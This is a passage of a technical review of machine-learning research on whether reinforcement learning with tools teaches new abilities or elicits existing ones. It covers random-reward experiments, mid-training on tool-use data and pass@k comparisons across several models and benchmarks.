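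The scoring method also changes which checkpoint scores higher before reinforcement learning. After answering, base models often invent another question and start answering it, and the grading program could take its number from that second answer. When the researchers cut each response off at the next question, the end-of-pretraining checkpoint's starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, while the mid-training checkpoint's rose only from 13.5% to 14.5%.

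The two checkpoints still diverged under the alternative scoring. Random rewards lowered the earlier checkpoint's average to 28.8% with its own responses and 21.2% with the other checkpoint's. They raised the later checkpoint's average to 38.4% and 39.3%, respectively. The researchers have not validated this scoring rule, but the results suggest that the earlier checkpoint responded to training, mostly by getting worse, and that part of the 79.5-point gain from correct rewards at the end of pretraining came from learning to stop after the answer.

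### Why the best run is misleading

The mean gain of 26.8 points, 5 billion tokens into mid-training, is the highest of any mid-training checkpoint. The full set of random-reward results looks much less orderly:

| Tokens into mid-training | Starting accuracy | Mean change over eight runs | Worst final accuracy | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 13.5% | +26.8 points | 2.5% | 77.5% |
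| 9 billion | 19.0% | +3.6 points | 0.0% | 78.0% |
| 13 billion | 19.0% | −11.8 points | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| 17 billion | 19.5% | −8.3 points | 2.0% | 28.5% |
| 21 billion | 26.0% | +13.3 points | 3.0% | 89.5% |
| 26 billion | 23.5% | −8.8 points | 0.0% | 32.5% |
| 30 billion | 15.5% | +1.0 points | 0.0% | 51.5% |
| 34 billion | 14.5% | +9.4 points | 10.0% | 40.5% |
| 38 billion | 21.0% | +1.5 points | 0.0% | 82.0% |
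| 42 billion | 11.5% | +20.4 points | 0.5% | 81.5% |
| 47 billion | 18.5% | +3.4 points | 0.0% | 67.5% |
| 50 billion | 20.5% | −6.7 points | 0.0% | 23.5% |

The mean change exceeded 10 points at only three of the twelve checkpoints and was negative at four. The average across all twelve was +3.7 points, slightly less than the +4.3 at the end of pretraining. Of the 96 runs, 56 finished below their starting accuracy.

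The range of outcomes changed in mid-training. None of the 200 random-reward runs from pretraining checkpoints finished at 50% or above, but 15 of the 96 from mid-training checkpoints did. Another 20 reached 50% at an earlier evaluation but finished below it. A related experiment used correct rewards for the first 50 steps and random rewards for the next 450. One run fell from 90.5% at step 100 to 3.0% at the end.

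A chart of the best run at each checkpoint hides how much the runs vary. At 9 billion tokens, the best run reached 78.0%, but the mean gain was only 3.6 points and three of the eight runs finished at zero. Picking the best run also requires knowing the correct answers, which random rewards were meant to exclude. Reachability avoids this problem because it is defined by the average over runs. By that standard, calling all of mid-training "autodidactic" overstates the result.

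The successful runs also departed from the prompt's format, which called for the final answer on a separate, marked line. When the researchers counted only answers in that form, all 15 high-scoring runs fell below 50%, and 11 fell to zero. So the model hadn't simply learned to follow the formatting instructions, though it may have learned to stop before inventing a new question.

### Code tasks and newer models

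*Probe with Participation Trophies* includes MBPP, a programming task in which the model writes a short Python function and the grader runs it against tests. At most pretraining checkpoints, even correct rewards left OLMo 2 at 0.5% or below, with one exception at 11.0%. All 16 runs with correct rewards from mid-training checkpoints finished between 16.5% and 27.0%, although three of the four checkpoints had started at zero.

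Random rewards again gave a few good runs and many poor ones. At 5 billion tokens, the best of eight runs reached 19.0%, but the average was 4.8%, below the starting 7.0%.

These results show that OLMo 2 became easier to train to write code once mid-training began, but not whether it became more likely to choose code for a mathematics problem, because every MBPP prompt asks for a Python function. The timing also varied by task. After only 462 billion tokens of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy to about 97% on a task of looking up facts in the prompt, while arithmetic could barely improve.

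The researchers repeated the arithmetic experiment at four checkpoints of a newer model, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy from 15.5% to over 90%, while random rewards lowered the average to 8.3%. After 4.2 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards still lowered the average. After 100 billion, they raised it from 30.0% to 47.7%, with four of eight runs gaining more than 10 points. In SmolLM2, an older 1.7-billion-parameter model, random rewards had little effect at any of the four checkpoints tested.

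The phases appear in the same order in Olmo 3 as in OLMo 2, but large gains from random rewards come later in mid-training. Both sets of results measure accuracy. To find out when a habit of using code first appears in a newer base model, researchers could count the programs that successive Olmo 3 checkpoints write for the same mathematics problems, before and after reinforcement learning.

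## Does adding tool data in mid-training change what reinforcement learning achieves?

*MidTool* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the first experiment described here that gave a base model records of multi-step tool use and then trained it with a reward. One copy each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base received 20.3 billion tokens of mid-training on tool use. These copies and copies without that mid-training then went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In most comparisons, reinforcement learning improved the mid-trained models more. However, much of that advantage comes from a few parts of the tests, and the fine-tuning gave every model a cold start before reinforcement learning.

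### What the corpus contains

About half of the corpus, 10.8 billion tokens, is technical text that Jiang and colleagues selected from web pages, PDF manuals and code repositories. Most of the rest is text that other models wrote:

- Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, a much larger finished model, turned documents into 7.7 billion tokens of questions, answers and conversations with tool calls. From a guide to installing the OpenVPN software, for example, it wrote a conversation in which an assistant issues the installation commands one after another.
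- Another 1.8 billion tokens are complete tool-use trajectories. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 wrote some of them around descriptions of real tools. The others came from Nvidia's published agent data and from recorded rollouts in synthetic environments.

The calls in the corpus use 2.6 million different tool names, so a model can't do well just by memorising a short list of tools.

The cold start used 100,000 examples from TOUCAN, a public collection of tool-use conversations. Reinforcement learning then ran for 64 steps of GRPO in 526 synthetic environments, with 32 tasks per step and 16 rollouts per task.

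### How much the reward added

Jiang and colleagues tested the models on three benchmarks. BFCL checks whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. MCP-Universe sets tasks on real servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. In τ²-Bench, the model acts as a customer-service agent. The table gives each model's score after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, with gains calculated from the unrounded scores:

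| Test and model size | Without mid-training | RL added | With mid-training | RL added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, 4B | 39.7 → 39.5 | −0.2 | 50.3 → 54.2 | +3.9 |
| BFCL, 8B | 47.6 → 45.8 | −1.8 | 51.1 → 55.1 | +4.0 |
| MCP-Universe, 4B | 13.2 → 14.5 | +1.3 | 18.7 → 23.8 | +5.1 |
| MCP-Universe, 8B | 15.2 → 15.7 | +0.5 | 17.8 → 25.2 | +7.3 |
| τ²-Bench, 4B | 8.5 → 13.0 | +4.5 | 12.2 → 20.0 | +7.7 |
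| τ²-Bench, 8B | 10.4 → 17.6 | +7.2 | 14.8 → 21.3 | +6.6 |

Reinforcement learning produced larger gains with mid-training than without it in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter model on τ²-Bench, where the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts rose by 10.1 percentage points without mid-training and by 4.7 with it.

Each BFCL total is the plain average of scores on two sets of single-turn questions and one set of multi-turn conversations. On the conversations, the reward helped even the models without mid-training, adding 3.5 points at the smaller size and 4.0 at the larger, compared with 1.0 and 5.4 for the mid-trained models. The totals for the models without mid-training fell because those models got worse at one of the single-turn sets, where the 8-billion-parameter model dropped from 51.2% to 39.6%. The mid-trained model of the same size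 stayed at about 55%. Mid-training therefore helped partly by protecting a simpler skill that reinforcement learning would otherwise have damaged.

Much of the gain on MCP-Universe comes from financial analysis, which makes up 40 of the benchmark's 179 tasks, judging by the pass rates. Reinforcement learning raised the number of tasks that the mid-trained 4-billion-parameter model fully solved from 9 to 18, with ten more in finance and one fewer elsewhere. At 8 billion parameters, the number rose from 7 to 17, and eight of the ten additional tasks were in finance. Without mid-training, the 4-billion-parameter model went from 3 to 4 and the 8-billion-parameter model from 6 to 9. These numbers are small, and Jiang and colleagues report only one result for each setting.

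Every model scored zero on MCP-Universe's web search tasks, with or without mid-training or reinforcement learning, so the test can't show whether some came closer than others. Jiang and colleagues conclude that search needs its own mid-training data, but the corpus did contain about 335,000 search and lookup calls, and Qwen's own finished models of both sizes also scored zero. Jiang and colleagues also observed that the models could call the search tool but didn't always use what it returned.

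### A better start or better learning?

The mid-trained models began reinforcement learning with higher rewards and improved faster at first. By the later steps, the other models had nearly caught up in the training environments, but they still did worse on the benchmarks. Models could therefore learn most of what these environments required through reinforcement learning without the extra data, but the skills they learned seem to have transferred better to other tools when they had been mid-trained.

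A higher starting score can by itself make GRPO more effective, because a group of rollouts teaches the model something only if their rewards differ. Suppose that each rollout either succeeds or fails, and that the model succeeds with probability $p$. The share of groups of 16 with both outcomes is then

$$1-p^{16}-(1-p)^{16}$$

At a success rate of 2%, this is 28%, or about 570 of the 2,048 groups in a run of this length. At 6%, it is 63%, or about 1,290 groups. These success rates are illustrative, but they show how mid-training could increase what the reward achieves just by making success more common at the start.

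The early lead may have another cause. The Agent World Model project supplied both the synthetic environments for reinforcement learning and some of the rollouts in the mid-training corpus. Jiang and colleagues don't say whether the two share tasks. If they do, the mid-trained models had already been trained on solutions to some of the tasks used in reinforcement learning. This would affect the training curves more than the benchmark scores, because the benchmarks have different tasks. A scan of the corpus for benchmark text flagged fewer than 20 passages, all false alarms, but it could detect only matching wording.

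### Which data made the difference?

Jiang and colleagues also gave the smaller base model different parts of the corpus, followed by the same fine-tuning. For comparison, they used a sample of about 20 billion tokens from Dolmino, the mid-training mixture that Ai2 made for Olmo 3:

| Mid-training data | BFCL | τ²-Bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| Dolmino sample | 43.1 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
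| Technical text only | 42.3 | 7.3 | 12.2 |
| Technical text and document-based conversations | 44.7 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Technical text and complete trajectories | 47.6 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| Full corpus | 50.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 |

The Dolmino sample had nearly as many tokens as the full corpus but lowered two of the three scores, so more training alone doesn't explain the improvement. Technical text without tool calls did little except raise BFCL slightly. Most of the benefit therefore depended on text written by stronger models that could already use tools. The document-based conversations, which came from a Qwen model, raised BFCL by 2.4 points over technical text alone, so GPT-5 and its successors can't account for the whole benefit, although training on the Qwen model's text is also imitation of a stronger model.

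On MCP-Universe, each kind of tool data lowered the score when Jiang and colleagues added it separately, but together they raised it well above the starting point. The researchers attribute this to documents teaching a model to work out what a tool needs and trajectories teaching it to carry out a plan. Chance may also have contributed, since even the model trained on the full corpus solved only nine tasks. The amount of data may have mattered too, since the partial mixtures were smaller than the full one.

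This comparison stopped before reinforcement learning, so it shows which data improved the models but not which data made the reward more effective.

### Reasoning data without tool use

In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex asks whether a model that has learned to reason well needs tool data at all. Yandex trained a mixture-of-experts model from scratch, with 80 billion total parameters and about 3 billion active per token. After 17.5 trillion tokens of general pretraining and two stages to lengthen its context, the model went through a final stage of 280 billion tokens on reasoning and tool use. Yandex counts this stage as pretraining, but under the definition used here it is mid-training.

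Yandex trained an early version of its model with reasoning data but no tool use in the final stage. It then gave this checkpoint and a Qwen base model with 35 billion parameters the same cold start on agent tasks. Yandex's model did substantially worse on most agent benchmarks. When Yandex added tool-use trajectories to the training before the cold start, the gap became much smaller, and its model matched or passed Qwen on some tasks. In its report, Yandex doesn't explain why Qwen was initially ahead. Qwen's training data may already have included tool use, but this can't be confirmed unless Alibaba discloses the data.

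Yandex then applied RLVR to versions trained with and without agent data, again after the same cold start. The version with agent data trained more stably and reached a higher level. This is the closest match to *MidTool*'s result in a non-Qwen model, but the report gives no scores, curves or number of runs for the comparison, so it is unknown how large the advantage was or whether the two versions started from the same level.

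*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* gives figures only from before reinforcement learning. With the same cold start, a checkpoint from before the final stage scored 31.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub, and one from after it scored 54.2%. On τ²-Bench, the score rose from 69.1% to 73.8%. The final stage combined reasoning and agent data, so these gains can't be credited to either one alone. Yandex also measured two of the agent data sources separately. About a billion tokens of search trajectories added roughly 3 points on a web-research benchmark, and software-engineering data added 3 points on a software benchmark.

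### Search agents and software agents

In *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on about 300 billion tokens to build AgentFounder, an agent that researches questions on the web. To avoid paying for searches, they had a model read a question and write only its plan and first tool call, without running the call. They also took existing trajectories and had a model write several alternatives for each step. The resulting training text lists the options at each step, identifies the original agent's choice and ends with whether the whole attempt succeeded.

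Su and colleagues then fine-tuned the original and the mid-trained model on three different datasets. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, the mid-trained model scored 4.5, 11.3 and 14.3 points higher than the original. But the original model still scored between 24.5% and 28.6% after fine-tuning alone, so it could learn to search from demonstrations without the mid-training. The experiments did not include reinforcement learning.

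*daVinci-Dev* (2026) reports a similar experiment for software engineering, using Qwen2.5 base models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Most of its data came from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code base. The researchers rearranged each one to follow the order in which an agent would work, with the problem and the relevant files before the edits. They also added about 74,000 trajectories in which the model GLM-4.6 edited real repositories and ran their tests. Three quarters of these attempts failed the tests, but the researchers kept them because they show how an agent responds to errors.

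On SWE-bench Verified, the value of the pull-request data depended on the fine-tuning that followed:

| Model size | Fine-tuning data | Without mid-training | With mid-training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | Weaker set | 34.8% | 39.5% | 4.7 |
| 32B | Stronger set | 53.0% | 54.1% | 1.1 |
| 72B | Weaker set | 38.0% | 46.4% | 8.4 |
| 72B | Stronger set | 56.6% | 58.2% | 1.6 |

The weaker set was a public collection of trajectories written mostly by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The stronger set consisted of GLM-4.6's successful attempts and had about six times as many tokens. Without mid-training, switching to the stronger set raised the larger model's score by 18.6 points, more than twice the largest gain from the pull requests.

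A cold start can therefore supply much of the same behaviour as mid-training with far less data. In the comparisons above where Jiang and colleagues or Yandex gave two models the same cold start, both models had already seen many examples of tool use before reinforcement learning. Those experiments measure what mid-training adds beyond these examples, and a better cold start might have left less for it to add, as it did here.

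Mid-training can also make the cold start unnecessary. After mid-training on both the trajectories and the Python pull requests, the 72-billion-parameter model solved 54.8% of the problems with no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. With the trajectories alone, it solved 47.1%. *daVinci-Dev* reports that the models could work as agents without fine-tuning only if their mid-training included trajectories.

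### Agent data in the newest open models

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Nvidia mid-trained its Nemotron 3.5 models. Agent trajectories make up 10% of the mixture, drawn from more than a million trajectories with 30 million tool calls. Most of the rest is natural software data, such as whole repositories and pull requests.

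In an early test with a 30-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens of mid-training, natural data alone raised the score on SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning from 59.7% to 60.5%, while adding trajectories to the mixture raised it to 63.5%. This agrees with *MidTool*'s finding that technical text without tool calls does little. Singhal and colleagues excluded the tools' replies from the training objective, as Li and colleagues did with the interpreter's output in ToRL. Including the replies lowered the score by about 10 points.

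Singhal and colleagues also ran a short test of reinforcement learning, with 20 steps of GRPO after fine-tuning. The mid-trained model started 2.0 points ahead on SWE-bench Verified and finished 2.6 points ahead, but neither model improved on its own starting score. They conclude only that the lead lasts through the start of reinforcement learning. The mid-trained model also broke the required format in only 0.03% of trajectories, compared with 0.34% for the other model. Attempts that break the format earn no reward, so a model that rarely does so loses fewer otherwise good attempts.

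Demonstrations may help only up to a point. Singhal and colleagues report that very long fine-tuning can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning, which they have seen in their own training and in other teams' work. For this reason, they keep trajectories to 10–15% of the mixture, but they don't test how a larger share would affect the reward.

Other developers give less detail. According to Singhal and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-Next's mid-training used trillions of tokens and combined pull requests with agent trajectories, but its report doesn't explain exactly how. GLM-5 had about 1.55 trillion tokens of mid-training, including 160 billion built from software problems and their fixes. The developers of Composer 2, Cursor's coding model, found that extra pretraining on code improved later RLVR results. This is further evidence that earlier data affects what RLVR can achieve,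 though it concerns code in general rather than records of tool use.

### When is tool use still "emergent"?

In ToRL, Li and colleagues called tool behaviours emergent partly because the model had seen no demonstrations in a cold start. The lack of a cold start is much weaker evidence of emergence if the base model saw demonstrations in mid-training. For example, an experimenter could take *daVinci-Dev*'s 72-billion-parameter model straight after mid-training, skip the cold start and reward only correct results. This run would meet ToRL's conditions, even though the model could already edit files, run tests and solve more than half of the benchmark before reinforcement learning began.

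Some of these demonstrations come from earlier reinforcement learning. Yandex added trajectories from its own reinforcement learning runs to its base model's training data, and Su and colleagues reused trajectories discarded from earlier post-training. A behaviour that a reward strengthened in one model can thus become part of the next model's prior. If that behaviour then appears early in the next model's reinforcement learning, the new reward may have had little to do with it.

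The available experiments don't show how reinforcement learning changes a base model's tool use with and without tool data in mid-training. They report task scores, which can rise because a model calls tools more often, chooses better arguments or makes better use of the results. To separate these causes, researchers could start reinforcement learning from *MidTool*'s two versions of Qwen3-4B-Base, without a cold start, and count the tool calls from the first step. Both versions would need the same description of the call format in the prompt. Otherwise, the version without mid-training might fail only because it didn't know how to write a call.

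## Can reward teach tool use that the base model lacked?

Tool data in mid-training can give a model habits that a later reward strengthens. Researchers disagree about whether the reward can also teach abilities the model lacked. Some argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Others argue that it can add new abilities, especially when the model has a working tool.

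### The case for elicitation

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR by giving both many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. The pattern held for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B in mathematics, and for other models in programming and visual reasoning, but none of these models had tools to call.

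A small example shows how pass@k curves can cross. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 30% of its attempts and the second in 2%. Training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Averaged over the two problems, the chances of at least one success are then:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
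| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Someone who asks each question once should prefer the trained model, but only the base model can ever solve the second problem.

The real differences at large $k$ are smaller. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and kept 821 others for testing:

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Test problems: pass@1 | Test problems: pass@256 |
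|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement on the test problems came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 barely fell. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4.

On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's responses on two of these problems, so it could plausibly have written them. By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions raised the whole pass@k curve.

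If the same holds for tools, reward would make good tool calls more frequent without increasing the number of problems the model could solve with the tool.

### How far can pass@k be trusted?

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues drew 1,024 samples per AIME 2024 problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Guessing may also favour base models, whose answers tend to vary more.

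To check for guessing, the researchers removed 12 AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, then read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had solved seven of these, at least five with a sound solution. The trained model had solved six, four with a sound solution. The sample is small, but the programming results support the same conclusion, and a model is unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by guessing.

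The small amount of training is a more serious limitation. The Omni-MATH runs lasted at most 450 steps, with eight rollouts per problem. A run with 32 rollouts per problem slightly improved pass@128, but the base model still scored higher. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger runs would change that. They also suggest that repeated interaction with an environment, which their experiments lacked, might let a model learn from experiences it couldn't generate alone.

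Pass@k also doesn't measure how a model solves a problem. A model could solve the same problems before and after training but switch from reasoning in prose to using an interpreter. To find out whether a reward taught tool use, researchers need to count tool calls as well as correct answers.

### Solutions that text alone can't reach

Lin and Xu argue that a working tool removes the limit that Yue and colleagues observed. Their formal claim concerns a model's *empirical support*, the set of complete responses $y$ to a problem $x$ that have at least some minimum probability $\varepsilon$:

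$$\mathrm{supp}_\varepsilon(p)=\{\,y : p(y\mid x)\ge\varepsilon\,\}$$

They state that, for some $\varepsilon$ and some family of problems, this set is strictly larger with the tool than without it. The proof uses the idealised hash function described earlier. For a correct response $y^*$ that contains an $m$-bit hash value, the probabilities without and with the tool are related as follows:

$$q_{\text{text}}(y^*\mid x)=2^{-m}\,p_{\text{tool}}(y^*\mid x)$$

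For a long enough value, the probability without the tool falls below any practical threshold.

A second theorem concerns length. Lin and Xu call a strategy feasible if the model can carry it out within a budget of $B$ tokens, counting the prompt and everything sent to or received from the tool. A program can stay short while the same work in prose grows with the problem, as in their earlier example of a long loop. So for any budget, some problems are large enough that only the model with the tool can finish them.

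The argument has several limits:

- It shows that suitable problems exist, not that they are common. Few competition problems depend on a hash value.
- It compares strategies, not answers. Adding the numbers from 1 to ten million one by one would overflow any context window, but the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives the total in a line. Lin and Xu would count these as different strategies, so a text-only model can lose one and still solve the problem.
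- The proof shows that a model with a tool *could* write any text-only solution by never calling the tool. It doesn't show that the model would still do so with probability above $\varepsilon$.
- The proof assumes the same language model on both sides. The theorem is therefore about what a tool adds, and would hold just as well if nobody had done any reinforcement learning.

In their experiment, Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B with a Python interpreter on 10,000 problems and compared it with Qwen3-8B working in text. They used the two AIME sets and 512 of the hardest Omni-MATH problems:

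| Attempts | AIME 2024: tool / text | AIME 2025: tool / text | Omni-MATH: tool / text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3% / 63.3% | 68.4% / 51.8% | 51.3% / 35.9% |
| 16 | 90.2% / 83.1% | 91.2% / 76.1% | 72.3% / 55.7% |
| 256 | 96.7% / 90.0% | 96.7% / 86.7% | 82.0% / 68.4% |

The model with the tool led the text model at every number of attempts tested. On AIME, its lead shrank to two or three problems at 256 attempts, but on Omni-MATH it hardly shrank. Of the 512 Omni-MATH problems, 15.4% were solved only by the model with the tool and 1.8% only by the text model. The model with the tool also led by about 9 points on the problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated least suited to computation.

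### Does the credit belong to the tool or the training?

Lin and Xu's comparison changes two things at once, because only one model has the interpreter and the training to use it. A fair baseline for measuring the effect of the training is the same starting model with the same interpreter but without that training.

Bai and colleagues ran that baseline in the experiment described earlier. They tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the trained version with and without code execution, on problems from the two AIME sets and two olympiad sets. Running code raised pass@k well above text alone, as Lin and Xu would predict. But when both models had an interpreter, the untrained one outscored the trained one at large $k$, the same pattern that Yue and colleagues found in text. In this experiment, the tool extended the range of problems the model could solve, and the training made it solve problems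 within that range more reliably.

The trained model did much worse without the interpreter because it had come to rely on running code. Comparing a trained model with and without its tool can therefore exaggerate how much the tool helps.

Other comparisons in which both models have the tool are more favourable to training. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on solutions containing code, then applied GRPO. Reinforcement learning raised pass@k at every $k$ they plotted, but the gains were largest with few attempts, which suggests that much of the benefit was greater reliability.

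The most direct claim that reinforcement learning extends tool use comes from Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search tool and trained it with GRPO on 200 questions. They then drew 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds of search. Each of the three categories had 100 questions:

| Category | Solved before training | Solved after | Newly solved | Lost |
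|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| A second search that depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

In the last category, the trained model's lead grew with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues saw. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach agents new capabilities.

The numbers are too small to establish this. Three mathematics problems changed in each direction even though the training involved no mathematics, so some of the changes are noise. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least as unevenly as five to one about 22% of the time. A model that fails a question 64 times may also still be able to answer it. If its true success rate were 4%, all 64 attempts would fail about 7% of the time.

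The trained model was also slightly worse with a single attempt in the last category, at 33.5% against 36.3%. Zhai and colleagues interpret this as trading some reliability for capability. But training rewarded correct single attempts, so the drop may instead mean that training on 200 questions achieved little.

Their own explanation is close to elicitation. They found that training made the model more likely to use search strategies it already had, without meaningfully adding new ones. Both models stopped benefiting after two rounds of search. The comparison with imitation favours reinforcement learning more strongly. A copy fine-tuned on expert solutions to the same 200 questions solved 73 in the last category. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the copy missed, and missed one that the copy solved. The copy also tried far fewer different sequences of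 searches, about 15 per question compared with 46.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separated the tool from the training at every stage of a run. Their models answered questions about images and could crop and enlarge part of a picture. The researchers tested 21 checkpoints of each model with and without the tool, and split the improvement since the start of training into two parts:

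$$\underbrace{\Delta\text{Acc}_{\text{with tool}}}_{\text{total change}}=\underbrace{\Delta\text{Acc}_{\text{without tool}}}_{\text{change in the model itself}}+\underbrace{\Delta(\text{Acc}_{\text{with tool}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without tool}})}_{\text{change in the tool's effect}}$$

Suppose accuracy rises during training from 50% to 60% without the tool and from 45% to 60% with it. A report that gave only the scores with the tool would show a 15-point gain from "tool-use training". But 10 of those points also appear without the tool. The other 5 arise because having the tool available lowered accuracy by 5 points before training and makes no difference afterward.

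Ma and colleagues found a similar result. Most of the improvement also appeared without the tool, and training mainly reduced the harm the tool caused. The models improved little at using it to fix answers they would otherwise get wrong. This was true both of Qwen2.5-VL, which had no explicit earlier training with the tool, and of the newer Qwen3-VL, which had some. Both models had already been instruction-tuned.

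### The starting point can decide whether tool use survives

A reward for correct answers favours tool calls only when they help. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, derive this for an idealised form of training. If $I$ is the share of responses that use a tool, $C$ the accuracy of those responses and $D$ the accuracy of the rest, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=I(1-I)(C-D)$$

Dividing by $I(1-I)$ shows that the log-odds of using the tool, $\ln\frac{I}{1-I}$, change at the rate $C-D$. If tool use had a constant advantage of 20 percentage points ($C-D = 0.2$), reaching a 50% rate of tool use would take about 2 units of training time from a starting rate of 40%, 23 units from 1%, and 46 units from 0.01%.

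In this idealised derivation, training can always reinforce a rare behaviour, though slowly. In real training, a behaviour that never appears in the sampled responses isn't reinforced. The derivation also assumes that every possible response starts with a positive probability, so it can't show how a missing behaviour might arise.

Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on examples with different numbers of tool calls and gave all three the same reinforcement learning. The reward depended only on the final answer. Averaged over five visual benchmarks, the results were:

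| Calls per tool-using example | Tool use before RL | Tool use after RL | Final accuracy with tools | Final accuracy without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% | 75.0% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| 2–3 | 58.5% | 20.8% | 67.7% | 70.6% |
| 4 or more | 50.6% | 5.4% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

Models trained with the same reward on the same questions ended up with tool-use rates from 5% to 75%, but their accuracy was almost the same. Even the model that used tools most did no better with them than without. A high tool-use rate after training is therefore poor evidence that the reward taught the model anything useful about the tool.

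Hu and colleagues suspect that the amount of reasoning before each call matters more than the number of calls. The one-call examples averaged 623 tokens of reasoning before each call, and those with four or more calls averaged 161. When they kept only the many-call examples with the most reasoning, accuracy after reinforcement learning rose on all five benchmarks in one version and on four in another, but tool use did not rise consistently.

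### Teaching a behaviour that starts near zero

To study how much the starting probability matters, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, changed it directly. Their task had no tools. The model had to produce one particular film quotation, and earned a reward only if its response contained the exact words:

| Model | Probability before RL | Probability after RL |
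|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

When fine-tuning first raised the probability to between 8% and 43%, all four models succeeded at least 92% of the time after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning that suppressed the quotation left all four at zero. Clay and colleagues count Qwen3-1.7B as a failure, although its rate rose about twentyfold and might have kept rising.

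Clay and colleagues then tried a dense reward, which gives partial credit for getting closer. With credit for similar wording, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. On one AIME 2025 problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 3.9% to 10.2% when only the right answer earned credit. It reached 92.2% when another model also gave credit for each of five key steps. They conclude that a dense, accurate reward can teach behaviours that the base model almost never shows.

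This is the best evidence that a reward can do more than select complete solutions the model already produces. But the behaviours that the dense reward taught already occurred at rates of about 0.5% and 3.9% before training. When the researchers first suppressed the AIME solution to nearly zero, the dense reward raised the model's partial credit but never produced a correct answer. The five steps also came from a known solution, so the reward carried a good deal of information about how to solve the problem. The model was trained and tested on that single problem, so the result doesn't show that it learned a general skill.

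*Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports a similar limit with a working tool. The model was first fine-tuned on tool use. Reinforcement learning on the number puzzle Countdown then raised its average from below one executed tool call per response to about one. Most of the gain in accuracy came from puzzles that the model could already solve some of the time. Puzzles with no correct answer among the sampled responses remained hard.

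Developers can reward the tool use itself. R1-Searcher's first training stage did this by rewarding Llama for searching, regardless of its answer. Lin and Xu gave extra credit to correct responses that ran code early, and the average number of code rounds per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. On one AIME 2025 problem, a quarter of the responses made more than 20 calls, which no response did after ordinary training. Accuracy didn't change. A reward can therefore make a model use a tool much more than it usually would, but the extra use isn't necessarily helpful.

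### Controls that would separate elicitation from learning

Five checks would make it much easier to tell what a reward contributed to a given result:

- Measure the starting rate. Researchers can connect the tool, use the training prompt and count calls before the first update. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour with a true rate of 0.1% even once, they need about 3,000 responses.
- Try to elicit the behaviour with a prompt. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, Li and colleagues inserted one sentence about using Python at the start of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The share of responses with code rose from 50% to 90% on 100 problems, with no training. If a prompt achieves as much as a reward did, the model already had the ability.
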